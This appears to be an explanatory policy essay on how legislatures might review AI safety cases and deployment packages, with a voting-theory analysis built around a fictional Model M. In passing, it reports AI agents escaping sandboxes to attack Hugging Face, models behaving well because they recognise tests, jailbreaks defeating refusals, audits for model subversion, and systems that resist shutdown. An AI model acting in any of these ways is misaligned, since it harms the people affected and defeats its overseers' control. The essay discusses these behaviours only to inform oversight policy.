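# How legislatures should review safety cases and deployment packages drafted by AI developers

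## What a safety case and a deployment package contain

A deployment package consists of a safety case and the terms of release for a powerful AI model. The safety case is the company's structured argument that the model is safe enough. The terms of release state who may use the model, for what, and with which safeguards. The company that built the model writes the package and is called the drafter. Legislatures can usually amend the texts they vote on, but they may only be able to approve or reject a deployment package.

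No law in force appears to require a legislative vote on the package for a single frontier model (a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time), and developers mostly decide for themselves. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks" and called for mandatory national requirements.

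### The parts of a safety case

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define a safety case as a structured argument, backed up with evidence, that a system is "safe enough in a given operational context". "Safe enough" is a claim about outcomes, so a developer must do more than show that it followed good practice or ran the latest tests. "In a given operational context" limits the claim to particular users, forms of access and safeguards. The developer bears the burden of proof, so a reader should treat the system as unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise.

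A safety case starts with a top claim, which Buhl and colleagues call the objective. The top claim is supported by sub-claims that together imply it if they are all true. The short branch below takes its top claim and one-year allowance from a sketch by Buhl and colleagues, and its biological detail is illustrative.

- Top claim: in the proposed setting, the model has less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more.
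  - Sub-claim: the model is not capable enough to cause harm on that scale, even if someone tries to use it that way.
    - Narrower sub-claim: it cannot give a person without training in biology the help they would need to make a dangerous pathogen.
    - Evidence: in a trial, untrained people who used the model did no better at the relevant laboratory tasks than people who used a search engine.
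    - Argument: experts identified these tasks as the ones where untrained people fail, so a model that does not help with them does not open the route.
    - Assumption: better prompting and add-on tools will improve the model by no more than the developer expects from one year of such work.
    - Stated doubt: the participants may not have known how to get the model's best work out of it.

The argument line is easy to leave out, but without it the reader can't see how a trial result supports a probability. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites a published AI example that gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, but no reasoning to connect the two.

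Few early safety cases will contain a numerical objective like one in ten million. Buhl and colleagues expect developers to begin with broad or indirect objectives, such as keeping a model below some threshold of dangerous capability. Where safety cases are part of regulation, regulators typically set the objective, but developers can also choose it. A legislature should find out who set the objective, because a developer that chose its own also chose the standard its safety case has to meet.

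Assumptions set the limits within which the case holds. A developer might assume that a safeguard withstands jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to bypass its restrictions), or limit the case to two years. Stated doubts, which safety engineers call defeaters, are reasons that would override the evidence if true. Buhl and colleagues also want the developer to explain how confident it is in each claim. The pages on assumptions, doubts and confidence are probably the most useful to an outside reader, but they are also the ones a company seeking approval has least reason to write fully.

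### Kinds of argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) sorts the ways a developer can defend the top claim into four categories, and later work at the UK's AI Security Institute builds on that scheme.

The simplest argument is inability, meaning that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Developers support this with tests for dangerous capabilities and studies of how much a model helps people with a harmful task. These methods are better established than those for any other kind of argument, though experts still dispute their validity. A larger problem is that the argument stops holding as models improve. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) classes a model's capability as "High" when it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and "Critical" when it could introduce unprecedented new ones. A model that reaches High in a field must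 have sufficient safeguards before deployment, so in effect OpenAI can no longer rely on inability there.

It then needs a control argument, which is that the model could do serious harm but safeguards prevent it. These safeguards may include filters on requests, limits on access, monitoring, and sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments. Buhl and colleagues note that jailbreaks have so far defeated trained refusals fairly easily. Sandboxes can fail too, as OpenAI learned in July 2026 when its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone and describes several layers of protection, each meant to limit the damage if another fails. A control argument based on layers needs evidence about each one and about whether a single attack could get through all of them.

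In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model reliably does no serious harm even where it could. This is much harder to support, since a model may behave well in a test because it has recognised the test. OpenAI says that during research it cannot yet fully rely on alignment, the match between a model's behaviour and its developers' intentions, and so depends heavily on containment. In a deference argument, the remaining category, the developer relies on other AI systems' judgement that the model is safe. Buhl and colleagues find no well-established way to support control, trustworthiness or deference arguments, though research on all three is under way.

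One safety case can combine these arguments, such as an inability argument for nuclear weapons and a control argument for hacking. The type of argument determines what evidence would refute it. A single convincing demonstration of a dangerous ability refutes an inability argument. It doesn't refute a control argument, because the developer has already conceded the ability, but an easy and repeatable jailbreak could.

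### Frameworks, system cards and audit reports

A legislature could easily mistake some of what developers already publish about safety for a safety case. A safety framework, for example, is a company-wide policy that applies to every frontier model the company makes, including models that do not exist yet, whereas a safety case concerns one system. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes such policies as protocols for keeping the risks of the most advanced models at an acceptable level. OpenAI (2026) has the Preparedness Framework, and in May 2026 it added a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices align with Californian and European requirements. Showing that a model complied with a framework is not enough for a safety case. Buhl and colleagues would also have the developer justify the framework itself by explaining why a model below its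 thresholds is safe enough to release.

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. Buhl and colleagues think system cards arguably already contain implicit inability arguments. The reader gets the results but has to reconstruct the reasoning.

An audit report is written by someone outside the developer. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose work it describes as "complementing our safety cases". Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reproduces the plan for one of them, Apollo Research, which will place six people inside the company for four months. They will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning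 behind any attempt would be detectable. Apollo will publish its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential material, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable.

These claims could all be sub-claims in a safety case. If Apollo confirms them, the case gets stronger, but someone else still has to argue that the whole model is safe enough to release. Such a report is useful to a legislature mostly because the developer, who wrote all the other documents, did not write it.

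### From nuclear plants to AI training

Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. Companies in hazardous industries had traditionally shown that their systems were safe by complying with specific design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that this approach did not push companies to examine the safety of their systems as a whole. Under the safety case approach, the company must identify the hazards and defend its solution, and the regulator judges the result. The practice spread to petrochemicals, rail, defence and aerospace, and more recently to healthcare, autonomous vehicles and high-rise buildings. There is little hard evidence that safety cases reduce accidents, though Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners consider them effective.

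In nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, a regulator must approve the safety case before it licenses the operation. Nuclear regulators are commonly involved from early on and comment on drafts while the developer is still designing the system, so they have already influenced the text by the time they decide whether to approve it. A legislature that first sees a package when the developer submits it has had no such influence. Safety engineers also keep the case up to date from the start of development until the system goes out of service, so it can change after approval.

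Researchers began seriously applying safety cases to frontier AI in 2024. The UK institute started a research programme on them that year, and its staff have since produced sketches and templates, including an inability argument for cyberattacks and a control argument. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their frameworks. Feakins and colleagues complain that much of this work uses the term without following the method, because it concentrates on the moment of deployment and neglects earlier design decisions.

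OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star", though it concedes that AI cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

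*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (Bu Shuqing, 2026), a report for the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn, describes the internal procedure for reviewing a safety case. Another team member writes a dissenting report looking for flaws in the case, and the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, each of whom can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the case, and a newly discovered flaw that could invalidate it triggers a plan to pause the affected runs.

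*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (The Indian Express, 2026) points out that these guidelines do not cover deployment. A legislature would be voting on deployment. By 18 November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to outside customers. On 30 November, according to *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (Anews, 2026), it proposed that all developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. Company executives hold the September vetoes, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the reviews, and elected representatives have no role in the procedure.

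### The package for Model M

A fictional Model M illustrates what a legislature would review. In tests without safeguards, it reaches a level comparable to OpenAI's "High" in both biology and cybersecurity, so its developer cannot argue that the model lacks dangerous capabilities in either field. The developer submits a package with five parts.

| Part | What the developer proposes | What the safety case must support |
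|---|---|---|
| Public release | Anyone with an account may use Model M online or connect their own software to it. The developer keeps the underlying model files private. | Risk stays acceptable when strangers use the model for purposes nobody listed in advance. |
| Cyber features | The public version refuses advanced hacking tasks. Security firms, banks and hospitals that pass the developer's vetting get a version that performs them. | Vetting keeps attackers out, and the public version's refusals hold. |
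| Biological safeguards | Filters block requests that would help someone make a pathogen or toxin. | The filters catch enough of these requests, even from people who are trying to evade them. |
| Monitoring duties | The developer scans use for signs of abuse and reports serious incidents to a regulator within 72 hours. | Monitoring reveals a failure early enough for someone to act. |
| Right to update | The developer may retrain the model, add tools or change safeguards without returning to the legislature, provided its own reviewers find that the safety case still holds. | What is true of today's model stays true of later versions. |

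The right to update fits badly with the rest of the package because a safety case describes a particular system. Buhl and colleagues want the case to specify which later changes it covers and which require an updated case. In their sketch, the developer must write a new one once the model improves by more than a set amount. Model M's developer has set no such limit and leaves the judgment to its own staff. Members have evidence about the current model, but they would also be approving its successors without any.

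The table also mixes factual and political questions, which the package puts to the legislature in a single text. Experts can test whether the filters stop most dangerous requests, but whether a private company should decide which hospitals get hacking tools is a political choice. A member could believe every claim in the safety case and still object to the company making that decision.

### Yes or no, and what happens after no

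Suppose most members would accept the other four parts but want the right to update to cover only minor repairs. Under an open rule, a member can propose that change, the majority can adopt it, and the final vote is on the amended package. Under a yes-or-no vote, members must accept or reject all five parts as the developer wrote them. Political scientists call a yes-or-no vote of this kind a closed rule, after the resolutions the US House of Representatives uses to set the terms of debate on a bill.

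A member facing a yes-or-no vote therefore has to compare the package with the fallback, meaning whatever applies if the package fails. If the fallback for Model M is no release at all, a member who dislikes the right to update but wants hospitals to have the cyber features may vote yes. The same member, with the same opinion of the package, may well vote no if an older, weaker model stays available to those hospitals on stricter terms. If the vote is only advisory, the developer can release Model M anyway, and a rejection may embarrass the company without stopping it. The developer can anticipate all this before deciding how broad a right to update to request.

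## The role legislatures have in AI releases today

Today the developer of Model M would not face a legislative vote. Laws on frontier models in California, New York and the European Union require developers to publish safety documents or send them to officials. California's law also protects employees who report serious dangers, and the EU's requires developers to evaluate their most powerful models, reduce the serious risks and keep the models secure. Agencies and courts apply these laws to individual models, and the legislators who wrote the laws have no formal role in doing so.

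### Who receives safety documents under current law

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework and, for each new frontier model, a report summarising the model's risk assessments. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows the Californian law. Neither state has an approval stage, so a developer that publishes its documents can release the model when it chooses.

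| Law | What the developer must provide | What the authorities can do |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A public framework and a public report on each new model. Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. | The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. |
| New York's RAISE Act | A public framework and public model reports. Incident reports go to the state within 72 hours. | An office in the Department of Financial Services oversees developers, and the attorney general can seek penalties. |
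| EU AI Act | Notice that a model is powerful enough to pose a systemic risk, technical documentation on request, and reports of serious incidents, all to the European Commission. | The Commission can demand safety measures, fine the developer, and require it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. |

Many developers have also signed the code of practice that accompanies the EU act. They send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model before putting it on the market, and must explain in it why the remaining risks are acceptable, so the report is closer to a safety case than a system card is. The Commission, the EU's executive, is also the only authority in the table with an explicit power to take a model off the market. The European Parliament helped to write the act but has no vote on whether a particular model stays available.

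Illinois has a similar measure, SB 315. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary on an OpenAI proposal of the same name, included it in June among "recent and pending" state laws. OpenAI considers SB 315's core requirements much the same as those of California and New York.

The US Congress has passed no equivalent. In June 2026 the White House issued an executive order that set up voluntary checks before release. In September the heads of six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump that relies mostly on voluntary measures, such as internal and external audits. Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

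None of these laws has the legislature vote on individual models. A California legislator who wanted to know about Model M would read the public report, with the developer's redactions, at the same time as everyone else. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also send the legislature a yearly summary of incidents, but it will be anonymized and will combine all developers' reports. The legislature has no procedure for changing one model's terms, so a legislator who objected to Model M's right to update would have to seek a new law that applied to every developer.

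### O'Keefe's approval procedure for government AI

In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe (2026) proposes that Congress vote on individual AI systems, though only those that the federal government wants to use itself. Federal prosecutors would need Congress's approval to use Model M to pick out suspects, but the developer could sell the same model to the public without that approval.

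The procedure would work as follows:

1. Congress lists the government functions in which abuse of AI would be most dangerous. O'Keefe calls them Protected Use Cases, and his candidates are criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments inside the country.
2. Congress bans AI from those functions unless a statute allows it. Officials who wilfully break the ban face civil and criminal penalties, and so do vendors who wilfully help them. O'Keefe would exempt testing and development, as well as classes of system that seem unlikely to threaten liberty, such as narrow AI tools.
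3. An agency develops and tests a prototype, with generous funding from Congress. It briefs the relevant committees as it goes and asks them which tests it should run.
4. The president submits a detailed proposal. It describes the system, the test results and the safeguards, and sets out who may use the system, for which purposes, how others will oversee it, and what changes officials may make later.
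5. The two branches negotiate, and Congress takes up an ordinary bill to authorise the deployment. Members can amend it like any other bill. Once the president signs it, or Congress overrides a veto, officials may use that one system. The ban still applies to all others.

The president's proposal closely resembles a deployment package, except that the executive branch drafts it. It goes through an approval procedure, so nothing takes effect until the legislature votes for it, and an open rule lets members amend the proposal. Members who liked a system but thought the list of authorised users was too long could shorten the list and approve the rest.

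The president keeps some bargaining power because he can veto a bill whose conditions he dislikes. But a veto would leave him with the fallback ban, so a president who wants the system has a reason to accept some conditions. Congress is less constrained because, as O'Keefe acknowledges, a statute can't dictate how later Congresses give their approval. O'Keefe wants each approval to be fairly specific, but a friendly majority could approve a system in a single vague sentence.

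One of O'Keefe's reasons for involving Congress is specific to government. Soldiers and civil servants restrain a president because they have their own values, must obey the law and can go to prison for breaking it. An AI system might obey every instruction, and it could eventually do the work of a whole bureaucracy. The Senate already must confirm the heads of government departments. O'Keefe argues that if a few systems do nearly all of a department's work, their design matters at least as much as the choice of its head.

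He also argues that Congress can't write rules in advance for every choice that affects whether a system is safe. Judging claims about a specific system is much easier. Senators at a confirmation hearing can assess a nominee's character without first defining good character in law, and he thinks they could assess an AI system in a similar way.

The argument about advance rules applies just as well to commercial models. No statute is likely to have anticipated exactly how Model M's developer would vet hospitals for its hacking tools. The argument about civil servants applies less easily, since the developer's ordinary customers can't arrest or prosecute anyone. The number of releases is also a problem. O'Keefe notes that the Senate would have little time for other business if it had to confirm every government employee, and commercial developers release new models and updates all year.

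O'Keefe expects the automation of government to go badly without closer oversight from Congress, though he takes seriously the objection that Congress is too gridlocked and polarised to provide it. He cites as precedents the early Congresses, which decided the exact number of troops and their daily rations, and Congress's close involvement in defence procurement today. These examples show that Congress can vote on particular items, but not that it can judge technical evidence, since a member needs far less help to assess a troop number than a claim about jailbreaks. For that reason, O'Keefe would give Congress its own AI research office.

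### Bills before Congress

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) would have Congress vote on changes to which AI systems it covers. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the bill in September 2025. It would cover systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The energy secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only after Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. A joint resolution needs a majority in both houses and then the president's signature, or enough votes to override a veto.

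This is also an approval procedure, but for a definition rather than a model. S. 2938 does not forbid amendments to the resolution, but in practice members would probably face a yes-or-no choice, because the resolution has to approve the secretary's rule. Members who wanted a different threshold would need separate legislation. If Congress does not approve the rule, the existing threshold stays in place. That could become a problem if developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power, because the secretary could not extend the law to those models until Congress acted.

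Under S. 2938, a programme in the Energy Department would test individual models. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on request. A developer that refused could not deploy its model, and would be fined at least $1 million a day if it did. But models would not have to pass the tests. The department would report the risks it found and recommend safeguards, and a developer that had cooperated fully could release its model even after an alarming report. Congress would receive the programme's findings as part of a yearly plan for permanent oversight, which could recommend licensing.

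The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the commerce secretary halt a model. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July 2026. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that it grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte had released with the Democrat Lori Trahan.

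Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would publish a report on each new frontier model before or when releasing it, with no waiting period and no need for anyone's consent. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The organisation would report at least every six months on whether the developer's safeguards were adequate. The House bill defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A private organisation would therefore be the first to judge how much benefit justifies a risk of mass death, which is as much a political question as a technical one.

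If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary. A catastrophic risk here is one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model would have to contribute by helping with a weapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The secretary could then issue an emergency order in two stages:

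- A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days. The secretary can issue it on a preliminary judgment, normally after giving the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request.
- A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it after making a new finding. The developer can challenge it in the federal district court in Washington, which may set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

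These orders would be more flexible than a yes-or-no vote. The secretary could suspend Model M's hacking version and leave the public version alone, or restrict one group of users until the developer added a safeguard. Unless the secretary specified otherwise, an order would also cover retrained versions, so the developer could not use its right to update the model to avoid the order. But the secretary could use this power only if a catastrophe were imminent, not merely because the terms were unwise.

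Congress would have a small role under the FRONTIER Act. Within three days of issuing an order, the secretary would send it, with the reasons for it, to four committees: Senate Commerce, House Energy and Commerce, and the Judiciary Committee of each house. The committees could hold hearings, but the Act provides no vote to approve, change or end the order. The secretary would also report twice a year on the orders issued and their outcomes. These reports would not have to cover warnings that the secretary received and decided not to act on, which committees might most want to ask about.

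The FRONTIER Act would also reduce the role of state legislatures. States could no longer impose their own requirements on developers for outside audits, incident reports or the disclosure of catastrophic risks. These are the main subjects of the laws in California and New York.

Some members of Congress would prefer to ban a whole class of systems. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would forbid the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to accelerate AI research, break into secured systems and keep running when a person tries to shut it down.

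Here Congress would make the main decision itself, before any developer submitted a package, through an ordinary bill that members can amend. Someone would still have to decide whether a particular model met the definition, and developers would have an incentive to argue that theirs did not. Related bills would give the decision on individual systems to the executive. For example, Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.

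### Rules drafted by the developers

OpenAI and Anthropic have each proposed federal rules for their own industry. In a blueprint published on 2 June 2026, OpenAI called on Congress to adopt the core of the state laws as a national standard and stop states from regulating the same risks. It also called for a larger role for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. Once CAISI has enough staff and expertise, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before public release.

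Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI could recommend safeguards, but CAISI's role is "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would make that decision, publish the findings and explain how it responded. OpenAI also writes that representative government, not companies acting alone, should decide how society manages frontier risks. Under its plan, however, elected representatives would set the procedure, and the company would decide on each release, even against the evaluator's advice.

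Khan thinks that publicity and later liability may be enough for most risks but not for catastrophes, because a lawsuit can't undo one. The blueprint also sets a deadline for evaluations, after which the developer may release the model anyway. Khan's other main concern is measurement, because CAISI would work out with the developers how to measure dangers such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. Those measurements would determine much of what the law required in practice, so the companies would keep a large influence over its effect even if Congress amended every line of OpenAI's proposal.

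Anthropic's approach seemed stricter at first. Eight days after OpenAI published its blueprint, Anthropic released a framework under which the government could block or reverse deployments that failed safety tests, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. By early November it had shared a draft bill with members of Congress. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the bill represents the proposals in the June framework (*Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*).

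The draft bill gives the government only a narrow power to stop a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government could act only against a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. A model could presumably do badly in tests without meeting the risk standard.

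Anthropic's draft differs from Obernolte's FRONTIER Act mainly in who has to go to court. The FRONTIER Act lets the commerce secretary stop a model by order, which the developer can then challenge. Under Anthropic's draft, the model stays available until the department persuades a judge. This protects developers from a mistaken or political order, which is a real concern for Anthropic. In March 2026 it won a preliminary injunction in a dispute with the Defense Department, which had designated the company a supply chain risk. But the draft applies only when a disaster is close, which is when waiting for a judge is most dangerous.

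Congress can rewrite both companies' proposals before it passes anything, but neither proposal gives legislators the power to amend or vote on the deployment package for an individual model afterwards.

### Congress after the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In an exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

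The new Democratic majorities are too small to override a Trump veto, which takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. On the current count, Democrats would need 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Trump has said he is "100% in favor" of superintelligence. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* notes that Democrats could still hold hearings and investigations if he vetoed their bills. Such hearings could examine a developer's safety documents but would not give Congress a say over whether the developer releases the model.

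Republicans and Democrats were already finding it hard to agree before the election. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that in late September Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar said their talks on a safety bill were at a standstill. In the House, Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also require disclosures and audits on recursive self-improvement. All pending bills expire with the current Congress in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

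Democrats also disagree about which committee should handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, declined in October to rule out a House select committee, which would concentrate on AI. Some incoming committee chairs have since lobbied against one to protect their jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee with members from both houses, but he lost the Democratic leadership election on 1 December to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position.

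More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and look into the causes of AI incidents. As an informal group, the caucus can't compel a company to hand over documents. A new committee could have that power, but it would not automatically receive the commerce secretary's emergency orders under Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, which sends them only to the four existing committees.

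## What a yes-or-no vote can win from the drafter

Suppose a future law required the developer of Model M to win a yes-or-no vote before releasing it. The developer would have to write terms that a majority could accept, but those terms may be far from the ones the majority would have chosen. How far depends largely on the fallback, which is what happens if the vote fails. Two economists worked out why by studying local budgets.

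Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, considered an official, such as a school superintendent, who wants the largest budget he can get and proposes next year's spending to local voters. If voters reject the proposal, spending goes to a level already set by law. Romer and Rosenthal call the official an agenda setter. Nobody else may make a proposal, so voters who want a smaller budget can't hold out until someone offers them one. When a legislature can only vote yes or no on a deployment package, the drafter is likewise the only one who can make a proposal.

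### The agenda-setter model

To apply the theory to Model M, put the possible terms of release on a scale from 0 (no release) to 100 (unrestricted release). Each member of the legislature has an ideal point on the scale and dislikes terms more the further they are from it, equally in both directions. If the members line up in order of their ideal points, the one in the middle is the median member. Her ideal is m, the fallback is q and the drafter's ideal is s. Everyone knows all three numbers. When q is below m, the vote works out as follows:

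1. The median member votes yes if the package is at least as close to her ideal as the fallback is. She therefore accepts anything from q up to the point equally far away on the other side of m, which is 2m − q.
2. If she accepts a package more permissive than the fallback, so does everyone with a higher ideal than hers, and together they are a majority. If she refuses it, so does everyone with a lower ideal. Her vote therefore decides the result.
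3. The drafter knows this and asks for as much as she will accept, unless it wants less than that. It gets the smaller of s and 2m − q.

Suppose the median member's ideal, m, is 40 and the drafter's, s, is 100. If the fallback is no release, at 0, the drafter submits terms of 80. The median member finds these terms 40 points too permissive and no release 40 points too strict, so she is indifferent. She votes yes because Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter approves. If the fallback is 30, perhaps because hospitals could keep an older system on tight conditions, the drafter can get only 50. Under an open rule the result would be 40 in both cases, because a majority prefers the median member's ideal to any other point on the scale.

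| Fallback | What the drafter submits | Final terms | Distance from the median member's ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 | 40 |
| 20 | 60 | 60 | 20 |
| 30 | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| 40 | Nothing | 40 | 0 |
| 70 | Nothing | 70 | 30 |
| 100 | Nothing | 100 | 60 |

If permissive terms of 70 already apply, members would approve only terms between 10 and 70. Any such change would leave the drafter worse off, so it submits nothing and the terms stay at 70. The bottom row is close to the current situation in the United States, where developers choose the terms on which they release models.

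In every row, the median member ends up exactly as far from her ideal as the fallback would have left her, so the drafter keeps the whole benefit of the agreement. The median member does better than the fallback only if the drafter has modest aims. For example, with s at 60 and a fallback of no release, the drafter submits 60 and she is 20 points better off.

Even under an open rule, members can amend a private company's terms but can't make the company release anything. If the developer would shelve Model M rather than accept terms below 50, amending them to 40 would prevent the release, so members who want the model would have to settle for 50.

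The power to reject can also have an effect when members never use it. A drafter that wanted 100 and submitted 80 has conceded 20 points before anyone votes. Cameron and McCarty (2004), in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*, warn that nobody can judge the strength of a veto from how often it is used. *How to Agree Without Agreeing*, a 2026 preprint on decisions by consensus, makes a similar point about sponsors who weaken their proposals in advance to avoid a veto. It calls this "proposal-side accommodation", which can end in unanimous support for the weaker text. A run of approvals for AI packages could therefore mean that developers had made concessions beforehand or that members would have accepted anything. Nobody could tell which from the votes alone, but earlier drafts would help.

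### Why a ban can help the drafter

Members who worry about AI might want the strictest possible fallback, a ban on any release they have not approved. Under a yes-or-no vote, a ban helps the drafter if most members want some release. In the table, a ban leads to terms of 80, which are further from the median member's ideal than the 70 that results from a fallback of 70. A ban is still better for the median member than a fallback of 100, but a fallback of 30 is much better than either.

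Romer and Rosenthal call their version of this result "seemingly perverse and paradoxical". They found that most voters can be better off if officials may raise some tax without their approval. If officials need approval for every dollar, a no vote leaves the public service with no money, and voters will approve a large budget to avoid that.

Their example is a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will pay for a new one, even though the old bridge's condition should not affect the size of the new one. If the old bridge is bad enough, every voter would prefer a cheaper replacement to the one that passes. The same could happen with Model M. Suppose three members have ideals of 30, 40 and 50, and the fallback is a ban. A package at 80 passes with the votes of the second and third members, even though all three would rather have 50.

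Romer and Rosenthal applied this reasoning to a bill before Congress in 1976 that would have made federal programmes justify their budgets from zero every five years. Its supporters hoped to cut waste, but they thought it might increase spending on programmes that Congress could not do without, because agencies could threaten members with the loss of the entire programme. For important spending, Romer and Rosenthal recommended a fallback above zero.

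For AI, a fallback above zero carries a risk that it does not carry for school budgets. Suppose the law allows a limited release of Model M, at 30, if no package passes. If members then learn that the model is dangerous and want no release, the drafter has no reason to submit a package, and the limited release goes ahead. Lawmakers could avoid this by making the fallback continued access to an older model whose risks they already know. A ban also remains a good fallback for members who want hardly any release. If the median member's ideal is 5, the drafter can win at most 10 when the fallback is a ban.

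The ban in O'Keefe's proposal for government AI would put pressure on the president, who drafts the plan, because Congress could amend it. Under a yes-or-no vote, the drafter chooses the terms and the ban puts pressure on legislators instead.

### Uncertainty about what members will accept

A drafter that does not know the median member's ideal has to guess how much to ask for. Suppose the fallback is a ban and the drafter thinks her ideal is 20 with probability 0.6 and 40 with probability 0.4. The drafter values permissiveness linearly, so terms of 80 are worth twice as much to it as terms of 40. It has two sensible options:

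- A package at 40 passes in either case, so it is worth 40.
- A package at 80 passes only if her ideal is 40, so it is worth 0.4 × 80 = 32.

The drafter submits 40. If the median member's ideal is 40, she gets what an open rule would have given her. If it is 20, she is no better off than under the ban. A drafter that knew her ideal would have submitted 80 in the first case and 40 in the second, for an average of 56, so not knowing it lowers the drafter's average by 16 points.

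This caution depends on how likely the drafter thinks the stricter ideal is. If it put the probability at only 0.4, the gamble on 80 would be worth 48 and the drafter would take it. Members would then reject the package whenever they turned out to be strict. Cameron and McCarty note that the basic theory can explain rejections only once it includes this kind of uncertainty, since a fully informed drafter never submits a package that will fail. Members therefore have a reason to keep their minimum demands private, and developers have one to hire lobbyists who can predict votes accurately.

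A higher voting threshold also makes a drafter ask for less. *Relaxing Electoral Constraints in Local Education Funding* (2022) covers California's decision to lower the share of votes needed to pass bonds for school buildings. Officials responded with larger proposals, which won less support from voters, and approved spending doubled. Raising the threshold for Model M should have the opposite effect. If a package needs two-thirds of the votes, the member who casts the deciding vote has an ideal of 30, and rejection means a ban, the drafter can get no more than 60. However, a higher threshold also lets a minority block terms that most members want.

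### Rejecting a package to get a better one

With full information, members do no better when the drafter can make another proposal after a defeat. Cameron and McCarty describe a 2002 result by the political scientist David Primo, who found that the proposer makes the same offer however many attempts it has. If the median member knows that the drafter will propose 80 each time, she gains nothing by waiting.

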